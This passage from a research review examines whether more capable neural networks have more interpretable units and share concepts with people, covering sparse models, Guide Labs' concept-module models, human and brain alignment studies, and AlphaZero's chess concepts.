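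Part of the sparse model's lead may come from the test. Its average neuron is active on no more than one token in 1,024, so the excerpts that don't activate it will rarely resemble those that do. But Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for every one, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

Sparsity has a price. A dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer reached the same loss, so the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to perform equally well. Across 35 combinations of width and sparsity, the loss approximately followed

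loss ≈ 1.696 × *M*^−0.038 × *K*^−0.015

where *M* is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. Cutting *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and a layer 2.3 times as wide makes up for it. The researchers see this as a route to larger interpretable models. There are obstacles, however. With 16,384 neurons per layer and *K* = 8, about 23% of the neurons almost never fired. The researchers also measured readability in only one sparse model, so they do not know whether larger ones would stay as readable.

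In another experiment, they trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to copy one of the sparse layers. Most of a sparse neuron's activity ended up in about 20 dense neurons, while each dense neuron drew mainly on about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined a sparse neuron that fires on "own" and promotes words for body parts with another that fires on "upon" and promotes expressions of time. Representing the same features with an eighth as many neurons made the neurons polysemantic, as the superposition argument predicts. The experiment doesn't account for the additional features a larger model would normally learn.

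### More neurons with the same number of weights

Widening a layer usually adds weights as well as neurons. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) added neurons without adding non-zero weights. They trained a small network until it had nearly stopped improving, then split each neuron into several, each keeping a different share of the original neuron's inputs. They removed the smallest weights until the expanded network had as many non-zero weights as the original, then trained both networks further.

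The researchers tested this on logical formulas. One formula had eight clauses of four inputs each and was true if all four inputs of at least one clause were true. A network with eight neurons got 78.7% of cases right. After the researchers split each neuron in two, accuracy rose to 99.4% when they kept the inputs of each clause together and to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random.

Random splits help because two clauses interfere in a new neuron only if all eight of their inputs land there. When each neuron splits in two, the chance of this is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of cases of interference falls to 1/128 of what it was. For clauses of *k* inputs and neurons split into α parts, it falls by a factor of about α^(2*k* − 1). As this predicts, different neurons' weights overlapped less in nearly every setting.

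Splitting neurons also improved accuracy in image classifiers. The gain shrank as the original network got wider on a fixed task, but it shrank much less when the researchers increased the number of image classes along with the width. This suggests that neurons in a larger network with more to learn can stay as crowded as those in a small one.

Kong and colleagues' result is about interference, which could fall without making neurons readable. They did not test whether people or language models could describe the neurons. Adding neurons was also not enough on its own, since networks with the same number of neurons and weights generally did worse when their new neurons could share inputs. The experiments used small networks and no transformers.

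### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights have to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). For each of several simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. When the researchers disabled a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance collapsed, which shows that the model relied on that circuit.

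Sparser weights made the models less capable, but larger models offered a better trade-off between capability and circuit simplicity. This is one of the clearer cases of size helping, though only over a limited range, since Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Circuit size measures only how much there is to read, so a small circuit could still contain a neuron that is hard to understand.

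*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) treats each weight as a unit and reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models, including Pythia-70M. This supports the case for sparse training, but the paper doesn't compare models across a range of sizes.

### A model with a built-in list of concepts

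Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, makes the strongest claim about scale. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) conclude that models trained with the company's method become easier to understand as they become more capable.

The method starts with a list of concepts. To build it, the researchers had a language model attach short tags to 44 million passages of text, which produced about 14 million different tags. They grouped similar tags, such as "missing dog" and "missing pet", and dropped groups that a language model judged incoherent. The language model named the remaining groups, and the researchers merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled every passage in the training corpus.

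The concept module sits between the network's last layer and its output layer. It splits the activations **h** into three parts:

**h** = **k** + **u** + **ε**

Here **k** is a weighted sum of directions for the labelled concepts, **u** is a weighted sum of 101,196 directions that the model learns without labels, and **ε** is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible token also splits into three parts. A user can see how much a concept such as academic publishing contributed to a particular word.

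The parts always add up exactly because **ε** makes up any difference, so an exact sum is not evidence that a direction matches its label. The largest model has nearly 135,000 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the directions must overlap, although the researchers write that the module sidesteps superposition by giving each concept its own direction. The advantage over an ordinary network is that researchers know which directions to inspect.

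The model learns to predict text and, at the same time, to detect the labelled concepts, capture the rest of **h** with the unlabelled directions, and keep **k** and **u** from carrying the same information. For much of training, the module also uses the correct labels in place of some of the model's predictions about which concepts are present.

### Trends in four measures

The researchers trained two families of models with the module. Models in one family predict the next token, while those in the other are diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens within a block of text. The researchers tracked four measures and used the smaller diffusion models to forecast the results for Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters.

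| Measure | Better if | Forecast for Steerling-8B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.157 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution (0 to 1) | Higher | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.870 | 3.770 |

All four measures improved with compute in both families. The smaller models with concept modules span only a 31-fold range of compute, from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, although the paper describes its range as three orders of magnitude. The only evidence beyond that 31-fold range comes from Steerling-8B, a model in the diffusion family that used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times as many as the largest of the smaller models.

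The forecasts are also uncertain. Compute alone explained between 49% and 75% of the variation among the smaller models. A second set of forecasts, which treated parameters and training tokens separately, fitted those models better. It predicted an independence loss of 0.624, so Steerling-8B did better than one forecast and much worse than the other.

Longer training did not steadily improve Steerling-8B either. Its alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of pretraining and ended at 3.73, while its independence loss rose sharply in the final third. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to their training schedules, which progressively hid more of the text and supplied fewer correct labels. They then changed the training method for a further stage, and the figures in the table come from the end of that stage.

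### What the measures can show

Three of the measures check whether the module does what its training rewards. Concept loss is the error in predicting which labelled concepts a passage contains. If *k*ₜ is the predicted probability of a concept at token *t*, the prediction for the passage is

*p* = 1 − Πₜ(1 − *k*ₜ)

The loss is −log *p* if the concept is present and −log(1 − *p*) if it is absent, averaged over all concepts. Almost all concepts are absent from any passage, so a low loss is easy to get. In a check on held-out text, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage. If each passage had eight correct labels, a rule that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8/33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022. The downward trend may still be real, but a loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the module recognises concepts well.

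Independence loss measures how strongly **k** and **u** vary together:

‖**Ψ**ᵀ**Φ**‖² / (*d*²(*n* − 1))

**Φ** and **Ψ** contain the values of **k** and **u** for *n* tokens, with their averages subtracted, and *d* is the number of dimensions. The formula does not correct for the size of the values. If **k** and **u** were both halved, the loss would fall to a sixteenth of its value, even though the correlation between them would not change. A lower loss in wider models could therefore partly reflect smaller values in each dimension.

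Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from the concepts:

(|**k**·**w**| + |**u**·**w**|) / (|**k**·**w**| + |**u**·**w**| + |**ε**·**w**|)

where **w** is the token's row in the output layer. This counts unlabelled directions as concepts. Suppose the three terms are 2 for **k**, 5 for **u** and 1 for **ε**. The contribution is 7/8 = 0.875, almost the same as Steerling-8B's average, even though the labelled concepts account for only a quarter of the total. The unlabelled directions outnumber the labelled ones by three to one, and none of the four measures tests whether people can predict when they are active.

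Known concept alignment comes closest to testing meaning. For each labelled concept, the researchers find the tokens that its direction promotes most. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how well these tokens match the label. For the concept of academic publishers, "Wiley", "ISBN" and "paperback" would be good matches.

This measure is also the company's best answer to the objection that it only tests what it trained the model to do. The labels mark that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, and pretraining does not directly train the concept's direction to promote matching words. Alignment still rose by about 0.45 points for every tenfold increase in compute among the smaller diffusion models. A later stage of Steerling-8B's training included short phases that trained this link directly, but that stage cannot explain much of the result, because alignment was 3.73 before it and 3.77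 after.

The reply is a strong one, but alignment still depends heavily on the labels. In a test at about 1.5 billion parameters, alignment reached about 3.7 when the researchers kept supplying correct labels half of the time, but stalled near 2.6 when they phased the labels out. A direction active on passages about publishing helps to predict those passages if it promotes words about publishing, so ordinary language-model training can probably teach this link indirectly. More text should help with this, and alignment did improve mainly with the number of training tokens. In the next-token family, the number of parameters had a negligible effect. The trend is therefore better evidence that more data helps than that a larger network does.

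The judge was Mistral Small 3.1, which had also named the concepts. It may have scored its own names too high, although this would affect the level of the scores more than the trend. The company also tested the names on people, who saw lists of words typical of each concept in the training text. They rated the library's names at 3.98 out of 5 on average and names written by other people at 3.50. This shows that the names make sense for the text, but the participants never saw what activates the model's units.

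### The cost in performance

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. Steerling-8B's score was about 11% below that mean in relative terms. The relative gap grew to 26% after training to follow instructions, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

These gaps reflect differences in compute and training data as well as any loss in performance from making the model interpretable. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute, and Steerling-8B's pretraining data contained little mathematics or code. Guide Labs did not train an 8-billion-parameter model without the concept module, which would have made a fairer comparison.

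Madsen and colleagues did train smaller models with and without the module, and they conclude that it raises the loss by a small, fixed amount. But the module accounts for 89% of all parameters when the rest of the network has 10 million, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models with the module at a disadvantage, so the larger ones appear to catch up faster with models that lack it. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 the researchers had forecast.

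The model also relies on ε, the part of its activations that nobody has interpreted. When the researchers removed ε from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, concept contribution became 1 by construction, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, fell from about 36% to 31%, so they kept ε.

### Size compared with training objective

The training objective seems to have a large effect compared with size. Phasing out the correct labels lowered alignment by about 1.1 points in a model of fixed size. At 0.45 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of that size would take nearly 300 times as much compute. Adversarial training also made synthetic images of the robust ResNet-50's units much more useful to people without making the network larger.

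Training a network to have readable units does not guarantee that they will stay readable as models grow. Softmax linear units worked less well at 64 layers, and weight-sparse models have so far been interpretable only at small sizes. Guide Labs has trained much larger models, but its measures do not show whether people understand the units of its largest model better than those of its smallest.

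The best evidence on size is that extra dimensions make units easier to understand when the features stay the same. The dense models trained on TinyStories had the same stories to learn at every width. Guide Labs used the same list of labelled concepts at every size, or about 105 concepts per dimension in its smallest design and eight in Steerling-8B. An ordinary language model has no fixed list and may use the extra dimensions for new features. Researchers could test whether the company's method overcomes this by training models with and without the module at several sizes and asking people to predict when each model's units, including the unlabelled directions, will be active.

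## Whether more capable models share fewer concepts with people

Having readable units is different from sharing concepts with people. In the nine-network experiment, networks with more human-like decisions did not have more readable units. Researchers therefore compare whole models with people, instead of testing single units, to find out whether better models share fewer concepts with people.

### Measuring similarity to people

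One method compares mistakes. Two observers who get the same images wrong probably rely on similar information, but simple agreement is misleading. If each is right on 95% of images, they must agree on at least 90%, even if their mistakes never coincide. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used a measure called error consistency, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *o* is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and *e* is the share we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose a person is right on 80% of images and a network on 70%. By chance they would match on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of images. If they match on 81%, κ is (0.81 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) = 0.5. The convolutional networks in the 2020 paper made very similar mistakes to one another, but their mistakes overlapped with people's only slightly more than expected by chance.

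Another method compares people's judgements of similarity with a network's. In the odd-one-out task, people see three images, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and pick the one that differs most from the other two. Researchers then calculate how similar the network's activations are for each pair of images, and count the image outside the most similar pair as the network's choice.

Neuroscientists compare models with brains by presenting the same images or words to both, then fitting a linear formula that predicts each recorded brain signal from the model's activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded signals for images or words not used in the fitting. The formula can weight the activations in any way, so a high score shows that the model contains relevant information but not that it uses this information as the brain does.

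### Training data and shared mistakes

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as chair, dog or airplane. They gave 85,120 answers in a laboratory with calibrated screens.

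Networks with more training data tended to make more human-like mistakes. A regression across the 52 networks found a clear effect of data (p < 0.001), but individual networks vary a good deal. These are averages over all 17 image sets:

| Network | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, BiT-M training | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.240 |
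| ResNet-50, SWSL training | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| ViT-L | 1 million | 70.6% | 0.222 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP ViT-B | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

CLIP had the highest error consistency of all 52 networks. To test whether better labels explained this, Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet relabelled with CLIP's predictions, but it did not improve strongly on any measure. A ResNet-50 trained by CLIP's method also did poorly on the altered images, so CLIP's success seems to depend on both its training method and its transformer design together.

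Size alone did not make mistakes more human-like. The BiT-M networks all learned from the same 14 million images, and they include three pairs that differ only in width. In each pair, the wider network had lower error consistency with people, by 0.010 to 0.048. These are small differences between single training runs, but they do not support the idea that larger networks see more as people do.

The benefit of data also depended on the images. People were more accurate than the networks on five sets of images (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred photographs, and images that combine one object's shape with another's texture). On these sets, a network's accuracy almost perfectly predicted how human-like its mistakes were. On the other 12 sets, where networks could be more accurate than people, more accurate networks did not make more human-like mistakes.

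Part of this contrast may come from how error consistency (κ) is calculated. Suppose a person is right on 60% of distorted images and a network on 95%. Even if the network fails only where the person also fails, they are both right or both wrong on 65% of images, against 59% expected by chance, so κ can be at most 0.06/0.41 ≈ 0.15. A network that becomes much more accurate than people will therefore have low error consistency with them, however similar its vision is to theirs. This may partly explain the low score of Noisy Student, the most accurate network in the study.

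Geirhos and colleagues suggest that data matter so much because networks trained on the same images rely on the same shortcuts. On sketches, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 both trained on ordinary photographs had an error consistency of 0.74. The figure was only 0.44 for two ResNet-50s when one of them had been trained on photographs redrawn in the style of paintings.

### Larger networks and judgements of similarity

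*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) uses 1.46 million choices by 5,301 people, who picked the odd one out from sets of three images. The images cover 1,854 kinds of object. Guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. The best possible match rate is about 67%, because people disagree about sets such as a knife, a table and a candelabra.

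The number of parameters had no relation to how often a network matched people's odd-one-out choices. Accuracy on ImageNet had a correlation of only 0.099 with this score, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. Scores differed substantially between networks of the same design trained with different objectives, but were similar across designs when the objective was the same. The pattern was the same for two further sets of human judgements, in which people arranged images on a screen by similarity.

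The researchers then fitted a linear transformation of each network's activations to some of the human choices and tested it on images of other objects. The transformation can change how much each property counts. Suppose the three images show a lemon, a yellow tennis ball and a strawberry. A network that gives most weight to colour will pair the lemon with the ball, while most people would pair the two fruits. If the network also represents which things are fruit, the transformation can reduce the weight on colour so that the lemon is paired with the strawberry instead.

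Scores rose substantially, which suggests that many networks have the distinctions people use but weight them differently. The highest scores, 60–61.5%, came from networks trained on images with captions and from one trained on a very large labelled collection. The captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, but the networks trained on them had similar scores. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that even larger datasets are unlikely to close the remaining gap.

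Alignment also varied by concept. Networks represented food and animals well, but matched people's choices less often when those choices depended on sport or royalty. For sport, the networks with the largest and most varied training data did much better than the rest. Some concepts that seem to be missing from a network may therefore just be rare in its training images.

### Accurate networks that use different evidence

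Other studies find that the most accurate networks have become less like people. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, examined which parts of a photograph matter for recognising an object. Their human data came mainly from ClickMe, a game in which players revealed parts of a photograph to help a network identify the object. The game produced maps of the important regions in nearly 200,000 photographs.

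For each of 84 networks, the researchers calculated how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the network's answer. To measure alignment, they correlated these values with the human maps and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two groups of people. DenseNet121 had the highest alignment, 38%, and alignment declined among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, had an alignment of 22%, the same as BagNet33, which was only 63% accurate.

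Even the highest figure is low. Half of the networks matched individual human maps less well than an average of all the human maps did, and that average mostly marks the centre of the picture. The method may understate the similarity of some networks, because it depends on how they respond to tiny pixel changes. A network with a noisier response would score lower even if it relied on the same parts of an object.

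In a second experiment, which did not use pixel changes, Fel and colleagues asked 199 people to decide within 550 milliseconds whether a partly hidden photograph showed an animal, and measured how accuracy rose as more of the important regions became visible. They again found that more accurate networks resembled people less, and BagNet33 resembled them most.

In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), from the same laboratory, tested how well 135 networks predicted activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. They used responses from 95 recording sites or neurons in two monkeys. Each monkey saw 14 photographs, shifted to many positions so that the researchers could map which parts drove the response. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted these responses less well.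 The recordings came from regions that respond strongly to faces, and 28 photographs are a small sample, but the researchers found the same trend in three public datasets with other images.

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report that, in the public data, the match with monkey neurons improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then declined. They also tested several hundred networks from the timm library, of which 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people and four did better. EVA-02, one of those four, matched the monkey neurons no better than MobileNetV3, released four years earlier.

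Size does not explain the decline. Linsley, Feng and Serre found no relation among the more accurate networks between how well a network matched neurons and its number of parameters, number of layers, variety of training data or type of architecture.

The trend lines in the 2025 paper follow the networks on the frontier between accuracy and alignment, which are those that no other network beats on both. Beyond the best-aligned network, this frontier has to slope downwards by definition, whatever happens to the average network. Comparisons such as the one between EVA-02 and MobileNetV3 are therefore better evidence, and they show a lack of progress more clearly than they show a general decline. The three papers also share several researchers and reuse some of the same human and monkey data, so they are not independent confirmations.

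Two studies that controlled training more tightly found that the match with brain recordings levels off as scale increases. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) reports on more than 600 networks trained from scratch with different numbers of parameters and amounts of data. Their match with human behaviour, by contrast, continued to improve with scale. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) found a similar levelling off with more training data and compute across eight brain datasets, covering single-cell recordings, brain scans and signals measured outside the skull. The decline among published networks may therefore come from how developers trained them for ImageNet.

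The 2026 study also found that the amount of brain data used to fit the linear formula affected scores more than anything else it varied. So a plateau can result from too few recordings as well as from a limit of the networks, and scores from datasets of different sizes are hard to compare.

A network can move away from human strategies and still use concepts that people recognize. In the examples that Linsley, Feng and Serre show, an ordinary vision transformer relied on watermarks and backgrounds, which people can easily see and name. Fel and colleagues consider it equally likely that the newest networks improved partly by exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet, which would mean that they use familiar evidence that people rightly ignore.

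### Training networks to match people

Training a network to rely on the same parts of an image as people do can make it more accurate, which suggests that accurate vision doesn't require unfamiliar concepts. Fel and colleagues penalized networks for relying on different parts of an image than the ClickMe players did. A vision transformer's alignment with the players rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. In the 2023 monkey study, six networks trained with the same penalty predicted neurons' responses better than any ordinary network did.

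Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, trained networks on similarity judgements instead. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the work when *Nature* published it. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers proceeded in three steps:

1. They adjusted a large vision network to imitate existing odd-one-out choices. It matched people 61.7% of the time on test images.
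2. They had this "teacher" judge large numbers of new image triplets from ImageNet.
3. They trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's judgements, including its degree of certainty.

They then collected new human choices at different levels of detail. Some triplets contained three broadly different things, some contained three things from the same category, and others tested the boundary between categories.

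| Type of triplet | Match with people before training | Match after training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Things of one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Category boundary | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The networks could exceed the agreement among people because the researchers scored them against the majority's choice, which is easier to predict than one person's. Before the extra training, most networks distinguished categories well but represented the relationships between them poorly. One network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. After the training, it placed lizards nearer to other animals.

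Two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision networks as they were before the extra training, but did much worse than the retrained networks. A training signal about human categories therefore improved performance on this test much more than far broader abilities did.

The retrained networks also improved in 32 of 40 comparisons when they had to classify images after seeing one example of each class. All of them became more accurate on a set of photographs chosen to be difficult for networks. So a network can become both more capable and more human-like, at least for ordinary objects, though improving its accuracy does not always make it more human-like.

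### Language models, brain recordings and reading times

Larger language models predict brain activity better, up to a point. *Scale matters* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from people with epilepsy, who had electrodes on the surface of their brains for medical reasons, as they listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. The researchers ran the transcript through language models with between 82 million and 70 billion parameters and used the models' activations to predict the signal at 160 electrodes.

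Each tenfold increase in the number of parameters improved prediction by roughly the same amount, until prediction levelled off at around 7 billion parameters. The trend also appeared in four models from the GPT-Neo family, which range from 125 million to 20 billion parameters and were trained on the same text. The larger models predicted the signals at about a third of the electrodes significantly better than the smallest did.

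Larger models have more activations per layer, which gives the linear formula more inputs. Hong and colleagues therefore compressed every model's activations to the same number of dimensions. The correlations fell, but they were still higher for larger models. A small model with random weights predicted the recordings much worse than the trained version, so the match also depends on learning.

One reviewer of *Scale matters* asked whether the plateau was a decline beyond 13 billion parameters. The researchers responded by comparing every model with every larger one across the 160 electrodes. Among the models above 13 billion parameters, only OPT-66B was significantly worse than some smaller ones, and they found no conclusive evidence of a decline in the other families. Because the decline appeared in only one model, it is weak evidence that very large models in general become less brain-like.

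The same reviewer questioned how Hong and colleagues chose electrodes. They had selected those whose signals they could predict with GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context, so the study might show only that larger models resemble GloVe more closely. Hong and colleagues replied that language models predicted the signals from these electrodes better than GloVe did, and that using GloVe avoided favouring any particular language model.

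The plateau could also be due to the short length of the recordings. Larger models still predicted the podcast's words better after their match with brain activity had stopped improving. Hong and colleagues suggest that these models have learned rare patterns of language that hardly occur in 5,000 words. When they fitted the formula on more of the podcast, prediction improved, so longer recordings might show further gains from size.

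Reading times show the opposite trend. People tend to read a word more slowly when they do not expect it, so researchers can test how well a language model's surprisal predicts reading times. A word's surprisal is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives it. In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported that surprisal from larger models in the GPT-Neo and OPT families predicted human reading times less well. The brain study also included both families, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

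Their analysis of individual words suggests a reason. Larger models particularly underestimated how long people spend on names, which Oh and Schuler attribute to the models' tendency to memorise sequences from their training text. For example, if a sentence gives the first name of an obscure historian, a small model might assign the correct surname a probability of 1/64, a surprisal of 6 bits, while a large model that has learned the name assigns it 1/2, a surprisal of 1 bit. The small model's surprisal better predicts how much someone who has never heard of the historian will slow down at the surname.

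Both results can be true because the studies test different parts of a model. The brain study takes activations from whichever layer works best and reweights them, so it measures whether useful information is present. The reading-time study uses the model's final predictions. A larger model can contain more of the information that people use and still predict text in ways that no reader could, because it was trained on far more text than anyone has read.

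The position of the layers that best predict brain activity fits this explanation. In the smallest GPT-Neo model, prediction was best about three-quarters of the way through. In the largest, the best layer for most electrodes was in the first quarter. Hong and colleagues suggest that later layers specialise in predicting the next word and so diverge from the more general processing in the brain. They also mention that the later layers of large models may contribute little.

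### Concepts in a chess program stronger than any person

A system that outperforms every person is the clearest place to look for concepts that people lack. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than the best human players.

In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues examined when human chess concepts appear during AlphaZero's training. They computed familiar quantities for chess positions, such as the balance of material or the safety of a king. At many stages of training, they tested whether a linear formula could recover each quantity from the activations in each layer. Many human concepts became recoverable, often during a fairly short period early in training. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games from successive stages and judged that AlphaZero learned what the pieces are worth before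 it learned subtler ideas about king safety.

AlphaZero therefore developed many human concepts without learning them from people. This supports the view that good solutions to a problem share building blocks. But being able to calculate a concept from a network's activations does not prove that the network uses that concept to choose moves. The method can also find only concepts that the researchers already know.

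In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They searched its activations for directions that separated chess positions in the lines of play it preferred from positions in the lines it rejected. They kept a direction only if another network could learn from examples of it and if activations from AlphaZero's own games represented it better than activations from human games did.

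Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and attempted new positions. All four did better on the new ones. People can therefore understand some concepts that are absent from human games. However, the sample was very small, and the researchers had selected concepts that were teachable. The experiment cannot show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people would fail to learn, or whether that share is larger in stronger networks.

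### Concepts without words

A concept that people can learn may still have no name. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in a 2025 position paper that people cannot understand AI with their existing vocabulary, because a model's concepts will often not match any word in it. They proposed inventing words for machine concepts that people want to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach to machines.

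They demonstrated the idea by adding a new word to a language model and training only the numbers that represent that word. One such word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. This shows that a new word can let people control a model's behaviour precisely. But people already have the concepts of length and variety, so the demonstration provides little evidence about how many unfamiliar concepts a model contains.

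If their argument is right, explanation scores could fall for the most capable models on Olah's curve simply because short descriptions lack the right words. Practice with examples might then help people understand the units more than a better description would.

Anthropic's interpretability team has had more success with ordinary language than that argument might suggest. In the team's December 2026 priorities update, Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. The company already uses these translations in its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

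This success is evidence against the strongest version of the vocabulary argument, since text would be of little use if most of a model's concepts had no approximate equivalent in words. But there could still be a gap, because a fluent translation can leave out the part that existing words do not express, and a reader who sees only the text would not notice the omission.

### What would show a widening gap

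Most of these comparisons cannot measure the conceptual gap, the extent to which a model relies on distinctions that people lack or cannot readily name. They check how well a model matches human mistakes, judgements or brain recordings. For example, a linear formula that predicts brain activity from a model's activations can give zero weight to activations that do not help. A model with every human concept and 10,000 unfamiliar ones could therefore score as well as a model with only the human concepts.

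In a direct test, researchers could sample units from models of several sizes trained on the same data and measure how much each unit affects its model's output. People would try to predict when each unit is active, first from a short description and then after practice with feedback. Another network would try to make the same predictions.

Comparing the results would separate several possibilities:

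| Result | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| People succeed from the description | The concept is familiar |
| People succeed only after practice | The concept is new to them but learnable |
| People succeed once the examples are sorted into groups | The unit mixes several familiar concepts |
| Only the other network succeeds, even after practice and sorting | The concept may be beyond what people can readily learn |
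| Nobody succeeds | The unit may have no consistent meaning, or the test may be too hard |

Larger models would share fewer concepts with people if a larger share of the effect on their outputs came from units that respond to one consistent thing but that people cannot predict from a description. For example, these units might account for 5% of the effect in a small model and 20% in a large one. If that difference disappeared once people had practised predicting the units, people would need new concepts to understand larger models, but they would be able to learn them.

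No study appears to have run such a test at even two model sizes. Schut and colleagues came closest, but they studied a single program and only concepts that had passed their teachability test. Guide Labs's models, which have labelled and unlabelled directions, could provide some of the missing data. If the unlabelled directions accounted for a growing share of the effect on outputs, that would be a reason to look for a gap, although many of them may represent ordinary concepts missing from the company's list.
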